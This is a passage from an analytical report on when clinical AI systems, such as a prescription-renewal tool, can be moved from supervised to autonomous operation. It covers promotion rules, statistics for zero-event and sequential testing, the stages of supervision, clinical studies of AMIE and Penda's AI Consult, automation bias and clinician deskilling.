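The Digital Apprentice, Weber and Taneja's framework, comes much closer to a usable rule. It promotes each skill separately, so an agent could renew lisinopril on its own while a human still reviewed all its warfarin drafts. A skill starts in an observation state, in which the agent produces no outputs. It then moves to a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews every draft, and next to a draft state, where a human approves outputs before they have any outside effect. In the final, autonomous state, humans step in only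 for exceptions. Moving from observation to the sandbox requires only a set number of observation sessions and a human's permission, which is reasonable because a supervisor still sees everything the agent produces.

For later moves, the agent must meet the conditions on its correction rate and, where one exists, its quality score. A human must also authorise the promotion on the record. After a demotion, the agent must meet all the conditions again and obtain a new authorisation.

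The main weakness for clinical use is that every correction counts the same. Doctors would correct 40 of every 1,000 decisions by both System A and System B, so each would have a correction rate of 4%. The quality score could in principle distinguish them, but an average can hide a safety problem. When Weber and Taneja changed the topic of the requests in their pilot, the mean score was still 0.930, but the scores were 0.870 for staying within safe limits and 0.770 for practical usefulness. A hospital would therefore need a separate pass mark for safety.

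Corrections can also lead to new mistakes. Chen and colleagues gave AI systems a detailed correction after their first error, and this resolved 73.6% of the errors, compared with 24.8% when the systems were only told to reconsider. But 30.2% of the corrected runs then introduced a new potentially unsafe element, compared with 19.7% of the runs where the systems were only told to reconsider. A rule based on correction rates should therefore check what the system does after each correction.

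Nobody has tested the Digital Apprentice clinically either. Its small pilot used professional-methodology material, and answers scored higher on safety for being "non-diagnostic", a goal that would not suit most clinical AI.

### A sample promotion rule

The rule below is an illustration for the lisinopril example. Its numbers are invented, and a real hospital would have to justify each of them, including the number of cases. The ideas of promoting each skill separately and recording authorisation come from the Digital Apprentice, and compliance with limits comes from the staged-authority framework. Under this rule, the database query would send the request from the woman with high potassium to a clinician instead of the AI.

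| Part of the rule | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Promotion | From review before action to review after action, for one version of the software |
| Operating scope | Renewals of lisinopril at an unchanged dose, at two named clinics, for adults who have taken that dose for at least a year, are not pregnant, and have normal potassium and kidney results from the past six months, with no later abnormal result. A database query separate from the AI checks these conditions. All other requests go to a clinician. |
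| Hazards | Renewal despite a new reason to stop the drug; wrong patient or dose; a patient left without tablets; too many escalations for clinicians to read properly |
| Evidence | 5,000 consecutive eligible requests. A clinician decides each one before seeing the AI's decision. Three other clinicians then judge both decisions without knowing which is the AI's. |
| Comparator | The clinicians' own decisions on the same requests |
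| Pass mark: severe errors | At most one AI error that a majority of the judges consider potentially severe |
| Pass mark: missed escalations | The upper 95% confidence limit for the AI's rate minus the clinicians' rate is below five per 1,000 |
| Pass mark: unnecessary escalations | At most 8% of eligible requests |
| Pass mark: subgroups | In no group named beforehand does the AI miss escalations at more than twice its overall rate. Groups with fewer than 400 requests stay under review before action. |
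| Pass mark: limits | No AI action outside the operating scope |
| Who sets the marks | A panel of doctors, pharmacists and patients, before the first case. The developer may advise but has no vote. |
| If the system passes every mark | The medical director may authorise the promotion in writing, or refuse it and give reasons |
| If the system misses any mark | Review before action continues. The developer may make one further attempt, on 5,000 new requests. A second failure ends the trial. |
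| After promotion | Any potentially severe error restores review before action while the hospital investigates |

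## Working out how many supervised cases are enough

The figure of 5,000 requests in the sample rule was invented. The number of supervised cases a hospital needs depends mainly on how rare a harm it wants to rule out, and a run of cases without harm rules out less than it seems to.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no harms, where a harm is any outcome the hospital has decided to count as one. Let *p* be the system's true harm rate, the share of renewals it would get harmfully wrong over an unlimited number of similar ones. Each renewal is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the renewals are independent, all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

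A system with a high harm rate would rarely get through many cases cleanly. The usual convention is to rule out every value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper confidence limit, *u*, at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

*(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

The range from zero to *u* is a 95% confidence interval for the harm rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, *u* is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have performed a procedure more than 30 times without a disastrous complication. With only ten cases, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

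| Clean cases (*n*) | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* | Harm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.20% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.239% | 0.240% | 1 in 418 |
| 5,000 | 0.0599% | 0.0600% | 1 in 1,670 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.0100% | 1 in 10,000 |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) governs the state's prescription-renewal pilot. The first two rows are the running totals of patients after the pilot's two fully reviewed stages. After 250 clean cases, a harm rate of 1.19% is still possible, which would mean almost 600 harms a year in a health system with 50,000 annual renewals.

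95% confidence means that a system with a harm rate of *u* or more would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system's rate is below *u*, because that also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the supervised cases were run.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If 50 patients each renew five times, the AI may misread the same record in the same way every time, so the 250 renewals could provide little more evidence than 50 would. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 cases with no reported harm doubles to about 2.4%.

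Requiring a run with no harm can also block good systems. A system that causes harm on average once in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without harm, as intended. But a system that is twice as safe still has only a 22% chance. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a harm rate of about 1 in 285,000, far lower than the hospital asked for.

### What one harm does

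A rule can allow for some harms if it requires more cases. After one harm in *n* cases, the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing one harm or none:

*(1 − u)ⁿ + n × u × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05*

The first term is the probability of no harms and the second is the probability of exactly one. For large *n*, the solution is about 4.74/*n* with one harm, 6.30/*n* with two and 7.75/*n* with three. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule of three loses its simplicity once an event has occurred, which makes comparisons between treatments awkward.

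One harm in 250 cases raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 1.2% to 1.9%. The sample rule allowed one potentially severe error in 5,000 requests, which gives an upper limit of 0.095%, or slightly less than 1 in 1,000. A hospital that wanted to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would need about 47,400 cases if its trial allowed one harm, compared with 30,000 if it allowed none.

The same paper warns that combining these limits can make the total too pessimistic. Suppose a hospital finds no wrong drugs, no wrong doses and no missed escalations in 250 renewals. The upper limit for each hazard is 1.2%, and adding the three gives 3.6%. But none of the 250 renewals had any of these hazards, so the upper limit for all three together is still 1.2%. It is better to count the combined outcome directly.

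### Why repeated checks mislead

Extending a test after a harm occurs makes an unsafe system more likely to pass. Suppose a hospital considers a harm rate of 1% unacceptable. A system with that rate has just under a 5% chance of completing a test of 299 cases without a harm. If a harm occurs, the hospital could extend the test to 473 cases and allow one harm, then to 628 and allow two, 773 and allow three, and 913 and allow four. Each of these tests would be valid if the hospital had chosen it at the start and used no other. But a system with a 1% harm rate has about a 12% chance of passing at least one of the five, and if the hospital kept extending the test indefinitely, the system would eventually pass.

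The carmakers' safety standard ISO 21448 includes a similar zero-event test. The distance a vehicle must cover without an event is −ln(*α*) divided by the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour, where *α* is the accepted risk of passing an unsafe vehicle. With *α* at 5%, this is the rule of three again. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted* (2025) explains that testers may not extend such a test after an event, because that would raise the risk of a false pass above *α*.

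### Wald's sequential test

Sometimes a hospital has good reason to check the results continually. Moving the system to autonomous operation earlier may benefit patients, and nobody should keep using a clearly dangerous system just to reach the planned number of cases. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a check after every case.

Before starting, the hospital chooses four numbers:

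- *p*₁ is an unacceptable harm rate, here 1%.
- *p*₀ is an acceptable harm rate, here 0.2%.
- *α* is the risk of promoting a system whose harm rate is *p*₁, here 5%.
- *β* is the risk of rejecting a system whose harm rate is *p*₀, here 5%.

After *n* cases with *x* harms, the hospital calculates how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the acceptable one. This is the likelihood ratio, *L*:

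*L = (p₁/p₀)ˣ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ˣ*

The test ends in promotion when *L* falls to *α*/(1 − *β*), which is 1/19, and in rejection when *L* rises to (1 − *α*)/*β*, which is 19. Otherwise it continues to another case. A system at the unacceptable rate has about a 5.1% chance of promotion. A system at the acceptable rate has about a 3% chance of rejection, which is lower because each harm raises *L* so sharply that *L* usually overshoots 19 when it crosses it.

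*L* starts at 1. Each clean case multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, so it takes 366 clean cases to reach 1/19. A harm multiplies *L* by 1%/0.2%, or 5, which takes 200 clean cases to cancel out. Including the harmful case itself, each harm delays promotion by about 201 cases.

| Harms so far | Promote at case | Reject if the latest harm comes by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 366 | Not applicable |
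| 1 | 567 | Never |
| 2 | 768 | 36 |
| 3 | 969 | 237 |
| 4 | 1,170 | 438 |

Wald's test needs at least 366 cases to pass a system, compared with 299 for the single clean-run test, but the single test would reject a system with an acceptable 0.2% harm rate about 45% of the time. A fixed-size test that kept both risks below 5% would need 913 cases and allow up to four harms. Wald's test would need roughly 570 cases on average for a system at the acceptable rate.

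Ruling out rare harms with this test still takes many cases. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 50,000, a system needs about 36,800 clean cases to be promoted, and each harm adds about 20,100 to that number. A system whose true rate lies between the two could be either promoted or rejected. The hospital must also know the result of each case before counting it. If high potassium can take weeks to appear after a lisinopril renewal, the hospital must wait that long before counting the renewal as a clean case.

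### Subgroups and pooling

Dividing any of these totals between drugs leaves a hospital with few cases of each. The formulary in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. If each patient renews one drug, 250 patients average 1.3 per drug, and one clean renewal gives an upper limit of 95% on a drug's harm rate. With 1,250 patients, the average is 6.5 per drug, which gives a limit of about 37% if every renewal is clean. The spread will be uneven, so common drugs may have dozens of cases and others none. Ruling out a 1% harm rate for every drug separately would take 299 clean renewals of each, or 57,408 altogether.

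Hospitals therefore have to pool some results, counting several drugs or patient groups together. A pooled limit applies to the average over the cases tested, so it can hide a small group's results, as the overall error rate did in the warfarin example. Suppose 240 of the 250 clean renewals are for vitamins and allergy tablets and ten are for apixaban. The pooled limit is 1.2%, but the limit for apixaban alone is 26%. An AI that mishandled one apixaban request in ten would still have a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

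A hospital can pool supervised cases for drugs that share a hazard if the AI has to do the same work to avoid the harm. For example, it can pool lisinopril and ramipril because both require the AI to find and interpret a potassium test. The formulary's classes are a poor guide to pooling, because its cardiovascular class contains these two drugs but also a purified fish oil and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. For lisinopril, the hospital should count patients with kidney disease separately, because they are more likely to develop high potassium.

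The mix of cases also has to stay similar after promotion. If apixaban makes up 4% of the test cases but 20% of later requests, the pooled limit no longer applies.

Driverless taxis show how a pooled result can hide a local one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four American cities from 2021 to 2024. But according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), they crashed at a higher rate than human drivers in one of those cities, Austin. Figures from Waymo up to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than the human benchmark. The earlier result may have been due to chance or a weakness that Waymo has since fixed, or the two analyses may differ because they count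 different crashes. In any case, the four-city average was weak evidence about Austin at the time.

A clean record from a small sample can be equally uninformative. Waymo (2026) reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. By the rule of three, the record is compatible with a crash rate up to 2.5 times the human rate.

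A *hierarchical model* estimates each drug's harm rate partly from that drug's results and partly from the results for similar drugs, relying more on the similar drugs when a drug has few cases. This makes better use of small samples, but it assumes that the drugs are similar. If a rarely prescribed drug is unusually dangerous, the model will underestimate its harm rate.

### The same calculation for self-driving cars

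*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the clean-run calculation to self-driving cars, with miles in place of cases. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

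The number of cases needed depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, a hospital could rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 with about 6,900 harm-free cases instead of 30,000, but a system with exactly that harm rate would pass half the time.

Proving that the cars are better than human drivers takes far longer. If self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. The 100-car fleet would take about 500 years. The formula for the number of miles is

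*n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²*

where *r*₀ is the human rate, *r*₁ is the rate expected of the new system, 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to the 80% chance of success.

The same formula works for renewals. If a clinic's doctors make four potentially severe errors per 1,000 requests and the AI makes 3.2, showing that the AI is better would take about 31,000 requests. If the AI makes two, it would take roughly 3,100, because larger improvements can be shown with fewer requests.

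These totals are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock point out that crash reports are incomplete and that human driving changes: the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A clinic would also have to estimate its doctors' error rate. If the AI and the doctors handled separate sets of requests, showing the 20% improvement would take about 70,000 requests in each set.

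Renewals are still much easier to test than cars. A health system with 50,000 eligible renewals a year could collect 30,000 in about seven months while doctors continued to check each one. At one minute per check, this would take 500 hours. That is a lot for one hospital, but several could share the work if they used the same version of the software on similar patients.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove self-driving cars are safe by test-driving alone before release. They recommend other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence arrives. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in their report. But Waymo drove these miles while running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after release. Its published comparison with human drivers also combines deaths with serious injuries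 and uses human benchmarks for city streets, excluding freeways, so it doesn't directly test the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

### When serious harm is too rare to count

A hospital that can't collect 30,000 cases can supplement the cases it has with other evidence. Each kind of evidence replaces some of the missing cases with an assumption.

Prior evidence might come from another hospital or an earlier version of the software. Bayesian statistics combines it with the new results by starting from a *prior*, a statement of how likely each harm rate seemed beforehand. Suppose an earlier trial found two harms in 2,000 cases, and the hospital has now seen 250 cases without harm. If the hospital treats every harm rate as equally likely before either set of results and gives the earlier cases full weight, there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below 0.28%. If it counts each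 earlier case as a tenth of a new one, the limit is 0.75%, and if it ignores them, 1.2%. The limit depends heavily on this weight, which should reflect how closely the earlier patients, software and working conditions resemble the new ones. Full weight would be hard to defend, since few radiology models in the analysis cited by Safavi-Naini and colleagues kept their performance at other hospitals. The hospital should choose the weight before seeing its own results.

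Evaluators who leave out prior evidence must still choose among "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) observes that these priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. After 250 cases without harm, a prior that treats all harm rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.40%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.20%. The paper recommends stating openly what is already known rather than using a deliberately cautious prior, because cautious figures can distort later decisions. This is good advice for a neutral evaluator, but a developer may judge the existing evidence too generously, so an independent panel should set the prior.

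Simulation can present the AI with dangerous situations much more often than they occur in practice. If 2% of lisinopril requests come from patients with a new high potassium result, 3,000 ordinary requests will include about 60. A hospital could instead create 3,000 realistic test records that all include a new high potassium result. If the AI escalates every record, the upper limit for its miss rate is 0.1%. Since only 2% of ordinary requests involve this hazard, the upper limit for misses from it is 1 in 50,000 requests. Showing the same limit without simulation would take 150,000 ordinary requests.

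The calculation assumes that the 2% is accurate and that the test records are as messy as real ones, with some results arriving late or recorded in a scanned letter. It also covers only the hazards that someone thought to simulate. For the same reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation* requires a test method to sufficiently cover both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Simulation works best alongside real cases. The evidence from Waymo (2023), for example, combined road miles with reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance.

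Severity scoring lets a hospital learn from errors that are less serious but more common. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a hospital needs about 96 events to estimate any rate to within 20%. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases, that means 960,000 cases. If reviewers find some potential for harm in 2% of decisions, 4,800 cases are enough to estimate that broader rate. But the hospital can use that rate to draw conclusions about severe harm only if it assumes that mild and severe errors rise and fall together. An update could improve the overall score by fixing many small dosing mistakes while leaving a rare, dangerous interaction untouched.

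Near misses are errors that someone or something stops before they hurt a patient, and they are more common than injuries. The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) made a similar argument about cars in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a discussion of the RAND report. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags would still stop many crashes from becoming fatal in a driverless car. By his reading of the report, about a million miles would then be enough. In the same discussion, Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the driverless cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

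Waymo's results suggest that the ratio of minor to serious events can change as well. Its cars had roughly 180 crashes with a reported injury up to June 2026. If the ratio had matched the human benchmark, about ten of these would have caused serious injury or death, but the published figures imply about three. This change is favourable, though three events are too few to measure the ratio precisely. A clinical AI could just as easily make fewer mistakes than doctors but more serious ones.

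Bishop's argument has a further difficulty when applied to promotion. Under review before action, the doctor is the equivalent of the seat belt, and promotion removes her. Suppose no patient comes to harm in 250 supervised renewals, but doctors stop three prescriptions that would have caused serious harm. The supervised service's harm rate then has an upper limit of 1.2%. For the unsupervised system, the hospital should count the three stopped prescriptions as harms, which gives a limit of about 3.1%. It could lower that figure if it had evidence that pharmacists would catch some of the same errors without the doctor's help.

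## Running the supervised stages so that their results count

A hospital can count the dangerous prescriptions its doctors stopped only if the doctors noticed the errors and somebody recorded them. That depends on how the hospital runs each stage of supervision. The four stages are usually testing on old records, shadow mode, review before action, and review of every case after action. Each stage tests something the previous one could not, and a badly run stage can make an unsafe system look ready for the next.

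### Testing on old records

In retrospective testing, evaluators run the AI on past cases whose outcomes they know. A hospital could give the renewal system last year's lisinopril requests, including every one from a patient with high potassium, and count how many it would have approved. This puts nobody at risk, and evaluators can repeat it for each new version.

The main weakness of testing on old records is that they contain more information than the doctor had at the time. If a potassium result reached the clinic three days after the request, the AI may find it in the file and appear to catch a danger that it would have missed on the day. Evaluators should therefore cut off each record at the moment of the decision, as Chen and colleagues did when they replayed hospital admissions in stages. If the system performs much worse on the shortened records, it has failed, even if it scored well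 on the full ones.

Old records also lack answers to questions the original doctor never asked. An AI that interviews patients will ask such questions, so developers often test it on actors, but real patients may react differently. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients at a Boston clinic rated Google's interviewing system lower on trust than actors had in earlier tests.

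### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests the AI on current requests, including their late results and scanned letters. The doctors never see the AI's advice, so they can't defer to it, which makes this the fairest opportunity to compare them with the AI.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, used shadow mode to study AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but may then ignore it. Penda turned the signals on for a random half of its clinicians and ran the tool silently for the others (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of visits from both groups.

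| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The signals helped locate errors in diagnosis and treatment but not in tests, although few visits ended on red for tests. That result is a failure in shadow mode, and a hospital that needed the AI to escalate bad test orders should not promote it. Green visits also contained errors. If Penda had stopped checking diagnoses in those visits, it would have left a diagnostic error unchecked in one of every five.

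Shadow mode can't show how clinicians will respond to the AI, or what would have happened to patients if its decision had replaced the doctor's. If the AI would have renewed lisinopril and the doctor refused, nobody learns whether the tablets would have caused harm. Shadow mode can also miss practical problems. Penda's staff discovered only after launch, while sitting in on consultations, that heavy use had made the tool too slow to help. Engineers had to rework it to answer in under three seconds on average.

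### When clinicians can see the advice

Penda's study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated 5,666 of the visits. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

But the raters saw only the written record, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

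The benefit also depended on persuading clinicians to act on the warnings. At first, clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved about as often as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. A hospital that tries the same approach should check whether clinicians under pressure to follow warnings also follow incorrect ones.

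*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients' health more closely. The trial randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial therefore showed neither a benefit nor a harm, even though expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes. Under a promotion rule based only on the written record, this trial would have counted as a clear success.

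An expert panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda's quality team had found no harmful advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases, 99 of which had enough documentation to assess. But that sample was too small to rule out a harm rate of up to 3%, and the audit covered an earlier version of the tool.

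Clinicians decided how to act on all of this advice, and followed it fully in only 195 of the 1,000 cases. The trial therefore can't show what would have happened if the advice had taken effect automatically. It was also too small to detect rare harms and had no non-inferiority margin set beforehand, so it doesn't establish equal safety. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

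### Review before action

Review before action shows how often clinicians change the AI's decisions, what kinds of error they stop and how long the checking takes, but not what the stopped errors would have done to patients. If the approval rate rises while the time spent on each case falls, the review may be failing because clinicians have stopped reading the cases.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with AMIE, Google's experimental system for interviewing patients. AMIE interviewed actors by text in 60 scripted cases, without giving them medical advice. It then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. Experienced primary-care doctors could edit both, and either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. For comparison, early-career doctors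 and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same cases under the same restrictions. The reviewing doctors didn't know who had produced each draft.

The reviewers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Yet independent physicians rated only half of the reviewers' decisions favourably, usually because they thought the notes needed different edits. The edits did not improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, and made the diagnoses worse in 21.7%.

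This is less damning than it sounds, because the reviewers could not improve a diagnosis that was already right. According to an automated grader, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The reviewers and the independent physicians may also have wanted different things from a note. Even so, Google could learn little from the approval rate about whether the reviewers were making good decisions. Checking AMIE's drafts also saved less time than a quick signature would have, taking only about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

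Brodeur and colleagues then tested AMIE with real patients, under much closer supervision. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It also wrote treatment plans, but neither patients nor doctors saw them, so AMIE's treatment planning ran in shadow mode. A physician watched every conversation by screen-sharing and could stop it for reasons fixed beforehand, such as potential clinical harm or serious distress.

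No supervisor stopped a conversation. With no stops in 100 cases, the upper limit on the stop rate is 3.0%, but the researchers switched to a faster model after the first 50 cases, and with no stops in 50 cases the limit is 5.8%. Supervisors also made three remarks to patients that did not count as stops. One checked for a possible emergency, one clarified when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. An unsupervised patient would not have had this help. Counting all three remarks as events raises the upper limit for the 100 cases to 7.6%.

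AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of the 98 patients analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who rated the hidden treatment plans found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's and the doctors', but considered the doctors' more practical and cost-effective.

These comparisons were not fully independent, because the clinic had sent the doctors AMIE's transcript before the appointment. In 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgment, which AMIE's list may have influenced. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these patients, perhaps because of that influence or because their complaints were easier to recognise.

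### Review of every case after action

When clinicians review every case after the system acts, the hospital can see for the first time what happens to patients when nobody stops an error in advance. The results don't show how the system would perform with only occasional checks, because reviewers still catch some errors before they do lasting damage.

None of these AMIE or AI Consult studies tested this arrangement. The closest example that Vedadi and colleagues describe is Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. Mo replies to patients directly, and a doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. The service excludes high-risk conversations. For a prescription renewal, a sensible deadline for the doctor's review would be before the patient collects the tablets.

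Reviewers may be slower to object at this stage, because reversing a decision means phoning a patient and admitting a mistake. A hospital should therefore compare their findings with error reports from other sources, such as pharmacists and patients. If those sources keep reporting errors that reviewers let through, the review has failed, even if the reviewers themselves record few errors.

| Study | Autonomy level tested | What remained untested |
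|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Advice, with shadow mode in the comparison group | Any AI decision taking effect |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Advice | Any AI decision taking effect |
| Vedadi and colleagues | Review before action, with actors | Real patients; advice sent without approval |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Live supervision of conversations; shadow mode for treatment plans | Unsupervised conversations; treatment based on AMIE's plans |

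### Why supervised results may not carry over

The results of a supervised stage depend on the patients and the clinicians as well as the AI, and promotion can change all three.

The patients in the Boston study were a selected group. Clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a suitable computer. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. Despite this screening, two of the 114 people who started a conversation had an excluded problem, because the reason recorded for their visit was wrong. Without a supervisor, AMIE would have had to detect this itself.

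Patients may also behave differently once the AI works unsupervised. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's presence made participants less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. And once people learn that an AI renews prescriptions within minutes, some may request a renewal when they would previously have booked an appointment about a new symptom. The system would then receive more dangerous requests than in the trial.

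The reviewers' performance is the hardest part of a supervised stage to judge. If they defer to the AI, the service may be little safer than the AI alone, and the trial will also undercount the AI's errors.

### Automation bias among clinicians

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. Those whose advice included deliberate errors scored about 14 percentage points lower, and their leading diagnosis was correct 18.3 percentage points less often.

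Both groups had access to AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that separates these two effects. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below baseline. Other evidence in the same review suggests that junior and non-specialist staff are the most likely to accept wrong advice.

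The largest effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A system close to promotion should be wrong much less often than that. It is unclear whether radiologists would notice rarer errors more easily or miss them because they had come to trust the system.

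Clinicians don't always defer to the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of specialists who had received an AI's summary of the patient with the notes of those who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which suggests that the specialists weren't copying the AI, though it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong summary. Clinicians at Penda often had the opposite problem, ignoring or only partly following most of the red warnings. The expert panel considered their response justified in only 284 of 1,000 cases.

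The timing of the AI's input may explain some of the difference. Penda's clinicians had already written down their own findings or decision when a warning appeared, while Dratsch's radiologists started from the AI's suggestion. A doctor who reviews the AI's answer before it is acted on also starts from that answer, so hospitals should expect her to behave more like the radiologists.

### Loss of clinician skill

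Routine use of AI may also leave clinicians less able to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that points out possible growths. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors who performed them found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

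Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it was observational. The two sets of patients differed in sex and in the use of sedation. The fall persisted after adjustment for several such factors, but others may have contributed. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. The doctors averaged 28 years of experience, so losing a fifth of their ability in three months would be surprising. They may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

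Even a temporary decline in clinicians' unaided performance would matter for promotion, because they must be able to take the work back if the AI is demoted. The decline would also make the AI look better than it should in the comparison with usual care if the hospital measured its doctors after months of working with the AI. Hospitals should therefore measure usual care before clinicians start using the AI, and continue to give them some cases to handle unaided.

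### A reviewer who misses half the errors

Suppose the renewal system makes 40 errors in 1,000 requests, and the most it can make and still pass is 25. A reviewer who notices only half the errors records 20, so the system passes with a measured error rate of 2% when its actual rate is 4%.

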